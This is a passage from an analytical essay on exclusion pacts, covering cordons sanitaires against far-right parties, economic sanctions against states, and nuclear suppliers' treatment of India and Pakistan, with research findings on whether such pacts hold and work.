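Shuttleworth and colleagues object to the usual way of judging cordons. Many mainstream parties adopt the far right's language and policies while refusing to govern with it, and the refusal lets them present themselves as a barrier against it. Those policies harm the people they target whichever party is in office. On this view, a party can break the cordon without entering a coalition with the far right, and counting far-right votes misses much of the damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues also reject the idea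 that mainstream parties copy the far right only under pressure, since these parties have long had the power to set the agenda and have produced exclusionary policies of their own.

Van Spanje and de Graaf's result is awkward for anyone who supports a cordon because they oppose the target's policies. The target's vote seemed to fall only when the cordon's members also adopted some of its policies, which gives the target part of what it wants.

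The objection is weaker when a member opposes the far-right party itself rather than its policy. Conservatives might want stricter border controls and still refuse to give the interior ministry to people they think would not respect the courts. They could copy the policy without hypocrisy. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on the purpose of the pact, which parties often leave vague. The scientists who boycotted KAIST named the assurance they wanted, but parties that refuse cooperation on principle seldom say what the target would have to do to be readmitted.

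Keeping a party out of office matters even after its ideas have spread. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite research showing that far-right junior partners have influenced economic, foreign and immigration policy, weakened civil liberties and attacked migrants' rights. A party in opposition has to persuade others to do these things.

### Do excluded parties become more extreme?

Excluding a party from coalitions removes one reason for it to drop positions that potential partners can't accept. The party may also lose its more moderate politicians, who want to hold office and can do so only by leaving. Van Spanje and van der Brug (2007) studied anti-immigration parties and found that the excluded ones moderated less.

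Later work has weakened that finding. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite studies by Minkenberg and by Akkerman, de Lange and Rooduijn, which found that far-right parties in government were no more likely to moderate than excluded ones. Some of the earlier result could be a selection effect, because mainstream parties prefer partners that already seem willing to compromise.

Individual cases don't settle the question either. The AfD moved far from its anti-euro origins while the other parties excluded it, and in November 2023 the state intelligence service in Saxony-Anhalt classified its branch there as right-wing extremist. France's National Front was also excluded, yet it expelled its founder, Jean-Marie Le Pen, in 2015 and later renamed itself the National Rally (RN) to look more respectable. Exclusion can give a party a reason to soften its image if its leaders believe this will win over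 voters or break the pact, but its policies may not soften as well.

Hardening is thus possible but unproven. The stronger conclusion is that letting a far-right party into government can't be relied on to tame it.

### Whose opinion does exclusion change?

A cordon could repel some voters and attract others, so it matters whose attitudes a study measures. In *Mainstream partisans’ affective response to (non) cooperation with populist radical right parties*, Russo and Schulze Brock combined surveys of 20,515 people who felt close to a mainstream party. The surveys were taken around the time of 36 elections in 13 Western European countries between 1996 and 2019. Respondents rated how much they liked each party from 0 to 10.

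Supporters of mainstream parties gave the far-right party an average of 1.71 points where it faced a cordon and 2.41 where it did not, after adjustment for factors including ideology, education and the party's size. When someone's own party worked with the far right in government, the predicted score rose from 2.91 to 3.71. It also rose slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7, among people whose party stayed out of the arrangement, although Russo and Schulze Brock had expected them to become more hostile.

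Countries with a cordon may differ from others in ways the adjustment missed, so the researchers also followed Dutch voters through the PVV's first period of cooperation with a government. In their summary, Russo and Schulze Brock report that mainstream voters liked the PVV more once the cooperation began and less again after it ended. Because the panel tracked the same people over time, it gives better evidence than the comparison between countries that party leaders' behaviour changes opinions. The later decline also suggests that a cordon can recover some of its effect after a breach.

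Both analyses concern supporters of other parties, most of whom already disliked the far right. A fall from 2.41 to 1.71 may make them less likely to switch, but few were close to switching. Neither analysis shows how exclusion affects the far right's own voters, who might become more loyal if they think the establishment is cheating their party. This rally effect could occur alongside the stigma that Russo and Schulze Brock measured.

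Belguise (2025), in *The Normalization of the Far-Right*, studied votes instead of attitudes. French local and legislative elections often have two rounds a week apart, and the top two candidates or lists always qualify for the second. Leading the first round without winning outright therefore brings publicity but no power. Belguise compared districts where the RN narrowly came first with districts where it narrowly came second. The full data covered 2,896 district elections from 2001 to 2024, 361 of them decided by less than 2% of the vote.

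A narrow first place raised the RN's share of the vote by 1.6 percentage points a week later. Turnout did not rise, so the extra votes came from people who would otherwise have voted for its opponents. Moderate parties gained nothing from narrow first places. The effect on the RN was 2.4 points before 2017 and absent afterwards, when its victories were no longer a surprise. In the early years, a narrow win made newspapers 20 percentage points more likely to mention the RN's candidates. People switched to the party even though the coverage was, if anything, more hostile than usual.

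Belguise's explanation is that some voters feel moral discomfort about supporting the RN, and that this discomfort eases when they learn how many of their neighbours support it. The study provides the best causal evidence on stigma, because the districts it compares were almost identical before the headlines appeared. It shows that stigma keeps some people from voting for a party even by secret ballot. It doesn't show that a pact between parties creates the stigma, because the RN's opponents did not change how they treated the party between the two rounds.

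This result should also worry members of a cordon. They can keep treating a party as unacceptable, but they can't hide its election results, and once it wins often enough, voters learn from one another that supporting it is normal. Stronger measures may delay this. French-speaking Belgium has combined its political cordon with limits on the far right's access to the media, and De Jonge attributes the cordon's effectiveness there to the combination. But Wallonia differs from Flanders in many other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the media limits.

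An announcement of cooperation with the far right may also change voters' attitudes quickly. *Partisan affect and political tolerance in the context of shifting norms* (2025) studied four cases and found that signals about possible coalitions had similar effects in each. It found no evidence that an existing cordon altered these effects, so years of exclusion do not seem to have made voters less responsive to such signals.

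### Why members defect as the target grows

Refusing to govern with a party that has 5% of the seats makes it only slightly harder for the other parties to form a majority. It gets harder as the excluded party grows, because the majority must come from the remaining seats. The table shows the approximate share of those seats that each side needs.

| Target's share of all seats | Share of the other seats needed to govern without it | Share of the other seats the target needs |
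|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 20% | 63% | 38% |
| 30% | 71% | 29% |
| 40% | 83% | 17% |
| 47% (Saxony-Anhalt, 2026) | 95% | 7% |

Parties that agree on little else must then govern together. They have to divide ministries among more partners and accept more compromises, which their own voters may resent. lmguirola argues that coalitions of the mainstream left and right also help the excluded party, because voters can no longer tell the governing parties apart and the excluded party becomes the only clear alternative when prices rise or the economy turns down.

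A larger target also increases the gain from defecting, which is *g* in the condition for staying in a pact, *g* < *pF* + *qV*. A centre-right party that might have to govern with three parties to its left could instead govern with one party to its right and get more of the policies it wants. *The Cordon Dilemma* (2026), a study of how voters judge cooperation with the far right in parliament, describes a trade-off for the centre-right between its commitment not to cooperate and its aims on votes and policy.

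The penalty *F* depends largely on the member's own voters. In a survey of 2,000 Spaniards in January 2022, Turnbull-Dugarte found that 77% of those who voted for the centre-right People's Party wanted other parties to treat the far-right Vox like any other party. Even on the left, only 28% wanted to keep Vox out of government, and about as many wanted it treated like any other party. Respondents held these views even though about three quarters of them called Vox radical right. The People's Party had little to fear from its voters when it accepted Vox's support in Andalusia after the 2018 election, and no cordon formed.

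Spanish voters may have adjusted their views to what their party had already done, so the survey can't show which came first. Opinion also varies by country. Davenport, Axelsen and Kudrnáč found in *Public support for cordons sanitaires against the radical left and radical right* that less than a quarter of Czech respondents rejected the idea of a cordon outright. A Czech party that broke a cordon would probably lose more support than a Spanish one.

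Parties that abandon an exclusion pact can return to it when they see the results. French parties used to withdraw weaker candidates from second rounds so that the RN would face a single opponent, and in 2017 the RN won only eight seats in the National Assembly. In 2022 several mainstream candidates refused to withdraw, and it won 89. The pact had not contained the RN's vote, and in 2024 the party came first in the opening round with 33.2%. Its opponents then resumed the withdrawals and kept it from victory, Shuttleworth and colleagues report, though it still won a record 142 seats.

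The cordon in Saxony-Anhalt is under much greater strain. The AfD has 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, three short of a majority. The CDU, the Social Democrats and the Greens have 31 between them. To reach 42, they would need 11 of the 13 seats held by the Left and by BSW, a party that split from the Left and is closer to the AfD on migration. But the CDU also excludes the Left, which makes it harder to form a majority without the AfD. BSW has ruled out electing the AfD's candidate for state premier, Ulrich Siegmund, but it rejects the cordon and is open to working with the AfD on particular policies.

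Members also can't tell who defects, because the parliament elects its speaker and premier by secret ballot. On 6 October the AfD's Tobias Rausch became speaker with 48 votes to 29 and five abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Saxony-Anhalt elects first AfD state parliament president in Germany* (2026). At least nine of his votes came from other parties. Some of the nine may have been following the German custom that the largest group provides the speaker, and may not be willing to make Siegmund premier, but he would need only three of them. The secret ballot keeps *p*, the chance of being caught, close to zero, so a member who wants to defect need only consider whether the pact would survive.

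The AfD could also gain from exclusion. According to the Journal of Democracy, an all-party coalition against it would support its story that the establishment is conspiring against the majority. Siegmund predicted on election night that his party would get "50 or 55 percent" if the state had to vote again. He was boasting, but the other parties have to consider that possibility when they decide how long to hold out.

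The parliament was due to choose a premier on 8 December. The Straits Times' *German parties hunt for consensus candidate to block AfD's Siegmund* (2026) reported the day before that the other parties had not agreed on a candidate. Siegmund needs 42 votes to win in either of the first two rounds. If he falls short and the parliament decides against a new election, the candidate with the most votes wins in the third. The AfD's 39 votes could then make him premier without any defectors if the other 44 members split their votes between two candidates.

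## Economic sanctions against states

Economic sanctions are restrictions that one or more governments place on trade, finance or travel to make another state change its policy. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. The United States starts almost half of all cases, often alone, so many sanctions are not strictly exclusion pacts. They are still the largest body of evidence on what happens when outsiders cut off a target. Governments also usually announce their aims, which parties in a cordon sanitaire seldom do, so researchers can check whether they achieved them.

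### How often sanctions win concessions

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). It examined 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and scored each from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning states got what they wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which required at least 3 on both. Some episodes had several goals or targets, which raised the total to 204.

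| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a state's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

An earlier edition, which covered 115 cases, also reported a 34% success rate. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes in that edition and accepted five. Pape credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sanctioning states demanded and nothing else explained the concession better. Of the other 35 cases, Pape attributed 18 to military force or a foreign-backed coup, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and judged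 three unclear. The five accepted successes are 4% of the 115 cases, or 6% of the 85 that Pape considered genuine sanctions. Some of the five were minor, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners.

Whether sanctions succeeded against Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, depends on how success is defined. Britain and the United Nations imposed them after the colony's white minority government declared independence in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues' earlier edition counted this as a success because the government gave way and the sanctions had cost the country an estimated 13% of national income. Pape replied that the sanctions did little for ten years, and that the government sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese military aid.

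Elliott, a co-author of the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The two sides were partly asking different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, and they stress that a score of 9 means only a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve their goal without military force. His question is more relevant to a pact of companies or universities, which can't use military force.

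They also disagree about whether greater economic damage brings more concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income in successful cases and 1.6% in failures. But they excluded the 1990s sanctions on Iraq from these averages as an extreme outlier. Iraq, one of Pape's main examples, lost almost half its national income for more than five years without giving in. Among the other cases, Pape found no statistically significant link between economic loss and success.

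Sanctions seem to succeed more often against friendly states, which have more trade and goodwill to lose. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial, but in only 19% where they had been hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile states also involved force or the threat of it.

### Unfinished cases and unseen threats

The newest figures come from the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The most common goal is to defend human rights, with 455 cases. Felbermayr and colleagues report that about 40% of these ended in total or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure. The other 40% are still in force, so the success rate rises to about two thirds if only finished cases are counted. Both figures are imperfect because ongoing sanctions that have lasted thirty years have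 probably failed, while those that began last year may still succeed.

The database's judgements of whether sanctions succeeded are based on official statements and press reports. A government that wants to end its sanctions has good reason to say they worked. Two of the database's creators told The New York Times (2022) that these judgements are partly subjective.

The database also leaves out threats. Drezner argued that targets likely to give in do so before sanctions begin, and Felbermayr and colleagues see a sign of this in the relative size of the countries involved. Before the 1970s, states were no more likely to sanction much smaller countries than other countries, but since the 1990s they have been, and the difference has grown. Felbermayr and colleagues think small countries used to give in when a large one threatened them, but can now find other trading partners and accept the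 sanctions instead.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi built a separate database of sanctions threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005. Iacoviello's 2025 survey of the research, in *International Economic Sanctions*, puts the success rate above 50% when explicit threats are also counted. This supports Drezner, but it isn't directly comparable with Pape's 4% because the database includes many disputes over trade and regulation, which Pape deliberately left out. Governments may give way more readily on a tariff than on a war.

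### Why larger coalitions have often done no better

Hufbauer and colleagues rated international cooperation in sanctions cases on a scale from 1 to 4 and found an average of 2.1 for both successes and failures. A larger coalition should have more power over its target because it has greater coverage, but governments seek allies when the goal is difficult and act alone when it is easy, so large coalitions take on harder cases. In attempts to win major policy changes, cooperation averaged 2.5 in successes and 1.8 in failures. For modest goals, it was slightly lower in successes than in failures.

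Coalitions also have drawbacks. Members who trade a lot with the target may agree only to weak measures, and negotiations give the target time to prepare. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose severe sanctions at once, but they acknowledge that ambitious goals usually require partners, who take time to persuade. The United Nations embargo on Iraq in 1990 was a rare case of near-universal sanctions imposed quickly, but by 1999 the coalition was breaking up.

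A leading state may have to pay its partners to join. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a country that can either impose an embargo alone or assemble a coalition. When the coalition buys a large share of what the target sells, it can achieve outcomes that no single country could. But paying partners to stay in the coalition may leave the leader worse off than acting alone, so the leader will pay them only if it values hurting the target enough.

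Bapat and Morgan (2009) note in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* that studies using Hufbauer and colleagues' data repeatedly found that unilateral sanctions worked more often than multilateral ones. Using a larger database that includes threats of sanctions, they found the opposite. Their results were consistent with the view that coalitions do better when an international institution takes part and when the dispute concerns a single issue, so that members can't easily settle for different things.

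Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) explains that an institution lets its members link sanctions to other business, so that a state which leaves the coalition risks losing something else it wants. During the 1982 Falklands War, Britain's partners in the European Community banned imports from Argentina. Italy and Ireland soon dropped out, but the others stayed, partly because Britain could offer them concessions in the Community's budget talks. In the condition *g* < *pF* + *qV*, the institution raised *F*, the penalty for defecting.

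Countries that formally join a sanctions coalition don't always put equal effort into it. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimated how much each country's trade with Russia fell because of the sanctions of 2022 and 2023. The estimated fall was largest for the United States and Canada and smallest for Britain and Japan. Even within the European Union, whose members adopt sanctions together, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland cut trade much more than Malta, Estonia and Latvia. Sabatini and Isard (2025) identify coordination between countries and government departments as one of the main difficulties in enforcing sanctions.

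### Who backfills, and why allies do it

Researchers call a state that helps a sanctioned country replace what it has lost a *sanctions buster* or a *black knight*. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the target had such help in 23% of failed sanctions episodes and 11% of successful ones. Episodes with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for those without one. Some of that difference arises because longer sanctions give the target more time to find a helper.

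Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of governments that undermine sanctions. Some give the target aid for political reasons and at a loss, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Others let their companies trade with the target for profit. These tend to be open economies that already trade heavily with the target, and Early found that they are often allies of the United States. An ally can expect mild treatment because Washington doesn't want to damage the alliance over a trade dispute. The United Arab Emirates, for example, hosted American forces while Dubai served as a hub for goods on their way to Iran. The states best placed to make a pact work may therefore face the smallest penalty for undermining it.

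Iran also shows how much backfilling can reduce the damage from sanctions. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020) estimates that sanctions cut Iran's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 55%, but that lifting them would raise Iranian incomes by only about 4.2%, because so much trade had moved elsewhere, especially to China.

### Penalties on banks and traders

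Members can try to stop backfilling by penalizing foreign companies that do business with the target. A 1996 American law threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but the government then waived the penalties for European firms, and Iran kept its access to Western capital and technology. Hufbauer and colleagues concluded in 2007 that such attempts to force allies to cooperate were very costly and had never worked.

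The United States had more success when it targeted payments. Iacoviello explains that from 2011, the United States and the European Union concentrated on blocking payments to Iran's central bank instead of stopping ships that carried Iranian oil. This discouraged companies from dealing with Iran, even in countries that had not joined the sanctions.

Dollar payments work as a chokepoint because most banks need access to dollars. Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from Iranian customers and $500 million from business that depends on the dollar system. A 2% chance of losing the dollar business is an expected loss of $10 million a year, so the bank should drop its Iranian customers even if it thinks it will probably escape punishment.

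A bank with little dollar business has much less to fear. The United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, but the bank kept handling trade between China and Iran. Governments can also prepare for such penalties. China has stepped up efforts to promote its own currency and build alternatives to Western payment systems, which Iacoviello attributes partly to what happened to Russia in 2022. Using the penalty may therefore make it less effective in the future.

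### Do citizens rally behind a sanctioned government?

Sanctions can fail politically even when they damage the economy, if citizens blame the foreigners who imposed them. Pape argues that pressure from abroad usually strengthens rulers, and that rulers can shift the hardship onto people with little power. In Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell under sanctions while the white population's standard of living rose.

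In *To Russia with Love?*, Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi tested whether the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 produced a rally effect. They used a trade model to estimate how much trade each Russian district lost to the sanctions, then compared how voting changed in districts that lost more and less. Exposure to sanctions raised the vote share of Vladimir Putin and his party by 13% (not 13 percentage points) in the average district, mainly at the expense of the Communists.

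Timothy Frye reached a different result in *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019). In two surveys, Frye told randomly chosen Russians about the sanctions and compared their answers with those of respondents who were not told. Learning about the sanctions did not increase support for the government, and it reduced support in some groups. It also lowered respondents' opinion of the countries that imposed the sanctions. Russians reacted more strongly to the annexation of Crimea than to the sanctions it provoked. Much of Putin's rise in the polls in 2014 therefore probably had little to do with sanctions.

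Most Russians had heard about the sanctions long before Frye's surveys, so reminding respondents of them may have changed few minds. Gold and colleagues measured real votes, but their method assumes that, without sanctions, voting would have changed in the same way in districts with more and less foreign trade. If the annexation was more popular in the exposed districts, or the government compensated them, the estimate would be too high. Both findings could also be right if people living through a local downturn react differently from people reading a sentence about it.

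Milder measures can also cause a backlash. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) reports that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from West Bank settlements increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. In a survey experiment that varied the kind of sanction and who imposed it, Israelis became likely to support concessions only in response to a comprehensive boycott by a key strategic ally, which the researchers considered very unlikely to happen.

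The Israeli and Russian election studies found a rally effect, while Frye did not. All three studies concern disputes over territory, where national feeling is strong, so their findings may apply less to sanctions over a trade rule or a safety standard. Sanctions can also weaken leaders. Iacoviello cites work by Marinov suggesting that autocrats who lack democratic legitimacy are at greater risk when the economy deteriorates.

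### Fear of blockade between the wars

The most serious criticism of sanctions is that they can make a dangerous state more dangerous. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, restricted Italy's credit and trade. They did not restrict oil exports to Italy, partly because they feared a wider war. The United States, a major oil exporter, was not a League member. Mussolini's government pushed for self-sufficiency and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings. Italy conquered Ethiopia in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions that summer.

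Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the League's sanctions against Italy not only failed but also did harm. Germans remembered the Allied blockade of the First World War and the hunger it brought, and the sanctions made another blockade seem possible. The German government sought *Blockadefestigkeit*, the ability to withstand a blockade, by stockpiling materials and making synthetic fuel. But Germany could not find enough oil, ore and food at home. Conquest was a way to get them, and every conquest made further sanctions more likely.

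Japan fits the argument best. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders had to either retreat or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies before their reserves ran out, and they attacked in December.

The main objection is that the desire for conquest preceded the League's sanctions. Hitler demanded land in eastern Europe in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before the League sanctioned Italy, and Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces Japan's search for self-sufficiency to army officers who had studied Germany's defeat in the First World War. This history supports Mulder's point that fear of blockade mattered, but it implies that the wartime blockade was a more important cause than the League's sanctions. The threat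 of sanctions probably influenced when and where these governments attacked more than whether they wanted an empire.

People also draw opposite lessons from the Italian case. Iacoviello says that weak and gradual sanctions gave Mussolini time to finish the war and encouraged self-sufficiency, which implies that the League should have included oil from the start. Mulder's account suggests that more frightening sanctions might have pushed Germany and Japan to prepare even faster. Both could be true, because the sanctions that would do most to stop the current target may also alarm states that expect to be next.

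### Russia since 2022

The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were the most comprehensive ever imposed on a major economy. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international system for payment messages. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that scholars almost universally expected the sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to make Russia withdraw. At the end of 2025, Russia still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine.

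It is harder to say how far the sanctions contained Russia, because nobody can observe how it would have fared in the same war without them. Its economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022, grew by about 4% in both 2023 and 2024, and slowed sharply in 2025. But much of that growth came from war spending on goods such as shells, which adds to national income but doesn't raise living standards.

Trade is a better measure, though still imperfect. Using data that end in 2023, Yalcin and colleagues found that the new sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24% relative to its trade with others. Because the figure is relative, part of the gap may come from Russia trading more with the others. Its trade with China, India and Turkey rose by more than the usual diversion of trade would explain, as if trading with them had become cheaper. Yalcin and colleagues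 think these gains may have fully offset Russia's losses, but they warn that their estimates need careful interpretation.

Sanctions can still contain the target somewhat when outsiders backfill by buying everything it has to sell, because it may have to accept lower prices. China and India bought Russian oil at a discount because Russia had lost its European customers. If Russia sells the same number of barrels for 15% less, it has less money for the war.

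Russia had also had time to prepare. Iacoviello cites research by Itskhoki and Ribakova arguing that the gradual increase in sanctions after the annexation of Crimea allowed Russia to build up its defences and adapt its supply chains. After 2022, weak enforcement and trade through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates prevented a collapse in its imports and exports. Turkey is a NATO ally of most of the sanctioning states, so an ally had again helped to undermine sanctions.

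The United States turned to secondary penalties in December 2023, when it threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled business for Russia's military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates began to delay or refuse Russian payments, even for some goods the sanctions did not cover. Traders switched to smaller banks and used more intermediaries, so Russia's imports continued but became slower and more expensive.

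## Nuclear suppliers and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested weapons before 1967, so the treaty lets them keep their arsenals but obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. A country that armed itself later can join only by giving up its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed.

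The countries that sell reactors and fuel could put pressure on states outside the treaty by refusing to trade with them. Those suppliers took almost two decades to agree on a common rule.

### A club of suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

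Kissinger brought together seven suppliers: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. They first met in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Political scientist Andrew Coe explains why the Cold War rivals had a common interest in the project in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, a debate about a book on American non-proliferation policy. If either superpower let its allies build the bomb, the other would do the same, and both would lose influence over them.

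France was harder to persuade because it had not signed the treaty and its diplomats feared joining what developing countries would see as a "cartel" of nuclear powers. But Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus. As a result, the group included most suppliers but had weak rules. Its first guidelines called for "restraint" in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, since both can produce bomb material. They also required inspection of listed exports, but not of all the buyer's nuclear activities (*full-scope safeguards*), because France objected. The members stopped meeting in 1978, partly because they disagreed about full-scope safeguards.

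The nuclear suppliers met again after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had advanced. Iraq had signed the NPT and had bought many goods with both civilian and nuclear uses that the group's list did not cover. In 1992 the members agreed to control 67 categories of these dual-use goods and to require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear supplies. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* says that the safeguards requirement does not apply to contracts signed on or before 3 April 1992. The group now has 48 members, but it is still voluntary and has no formal way to punish members that break its rules.

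### What exclusion cost India

Western suppliers had cut India off long before the 1992 rule, so it had to find its own uranium, make its own fuel and heavy water, and design its own reactors. In 1983 its government estimated that its uranium reserves could support 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000. In the early 2000s it had only 2,720 megawatts, according to the India Environment Portal's *Scraping the barrel*. India had less than half the uranium it needed, and the government had postponed the 10,000-megawatt target to 2010.

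Exclusion probably wasn't the only cause of the delay. In October 2026, 18 years after the group reopened trade, India had 24 reactors with a combined capacity of about 7,900 megawatts, less than the government had once expected to have by 2000. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* says that the trade ban hampered the programme and that an Indian liability law has also limited foreign suppliers since 2010.

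The association, which represents the nuclear industry and is sympathetic to India, credits isolation with making the country self-sufficient. Its *India, China & NPT* reports that a large fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, started its first chain reaction in April 2026. But India had outlined a plan in 1954 to move from ordinary reactors to breeders, and then to its plentiful thorium. Exclusion therefore seems to have reinforced India's existing preference for self-reliance, a smaller effect than the association implies.

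The suppliers did not get the concession they wanted from India. India could sign the treaty only if it disarmed, and its main political parties all supported the weapons programme because they distrusted China and Pakistan. The programme moved slowly after 1974, perhaps partly because of trade restrictions, but India conducted several more tests in May 1998.

### How India won an exemption

The United States, which had done most to create the group, pressed to readmit India. In 2005 it agreed with India to resume civilian nuclear trade. The NZ Herald reported the American argument that the deal would create a strategic partnership with the world's largest democracy, help India meet its energy needs and open a market worth billions of dollars. India agreed to place 14 power reactors under inspection and close a research reactor, but it kept its weapons and did not open its military facilities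 or existing breeder reactors to inspectors.

The US-India nuclear deal needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, and any of the group's 45 members at the time could have blocked it. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls for stricter terms, according to the Arms Control Association. They wanted trade to stop if India tested again, and a ban on sales of technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel. India insisted on a "clean" exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest but gave way in September 2008 after small changes to the text. New Zealand's prime minister had spoken to President George W. Bush and India's prime minister in the preceding weeks.

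Members also gave each other assurances that do not appear in the exemption. A diplomat told Varadarajan (2008) that no government currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider whether India was keeping its commitments before approving any sale. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, warned that Indian officials thought they had secured fuel supplies that would soften the consequences of another nuclear test, while members thought that India had made a political commitment not to test and that they could isolate it again if it did.

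Squassoni (2008) objected that India had gained many of the treaty's rights with none of its responsibilities. The World Nuclear Association replies that India accepted tighter controls than other nuclear-armed countries. Opening more reactors to inspectors was a real concession by India, but a much smaller one than the suppliers had demanded for decades.

The episode shows that a member can escape a pact's restrictions by getting the rules changed, which the condition *g* < *pF* + *qV* doesn't account for. As India's economy grew, the United States had more to gain from dealing with it. The United States was powerful enough to get the rule changed, so it didn't have to defect and risk a penalty. A pact can therefore fail when its strongest member no longer wants to exclude the target, even if every other member would prefer to continue.

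India applied to join the group in 2016, but its application remained undecided in late 2024. China led the opposition, arguing that the members should first agree on an approach to all states outside the treaty. The consensus rule that reassured France in 1975 has allowed China to keep India out.

### Pakistan's other suppliers

Pakistan evaded the suppliers' export controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and knew which companies made their parts. Pakistani agents then used front companies to buy components, often from European firms. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

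American policy also made it easier for Pakistan to develop nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. It gave Pakistan military aid and largely ignored the weapons programme, as Saunders and colleagues recount. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, weeks after India did.

China has since built the power reactors that Pakistan runs. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and said later sales were part of an earlier agreement, although other members disputed this. The exemption for older contracts had made it easier for suppliers to accept the 1992 rule, but it also gave China an argument for continuing to supply Pakistan.

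Pakistan wanted terms like India's, but the United States and the Nuclear Suppliers Group refused because of Pakistan's record of spreading nuclear technology. India had no such record, and it offered a much larger market. A holdout with little to sell, buy or offer as an ally would have less chance of special treatment.

### Deterring states that have not started

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have mostly failed to halt existing ones. India and Pakistan suggest that exclusion does little to stop a determined government, but Miller argues that focusing on such cases overlooks the states that were deterred.

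Miller argues that the threat works only if it is credible and the country depends on the United States. In the 1970s Congress made the threat more credible by requiring penalties by law for countries that took certain steps towards the bomb. Miller measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. The study combined a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions cases and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

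Once the threat was credible, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only two, Iran and Iraq, have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher. Both depended very little on the United States.

Sanctions succeeded against only three of 22 programmes already under way, or about 14%. As with the economic sanctions that Drezner studied, this count leaves out governments that gave in before sanctions were imposed. In the nuclear case, those governments never started a programme, so there may not even have been a specific threat to record.

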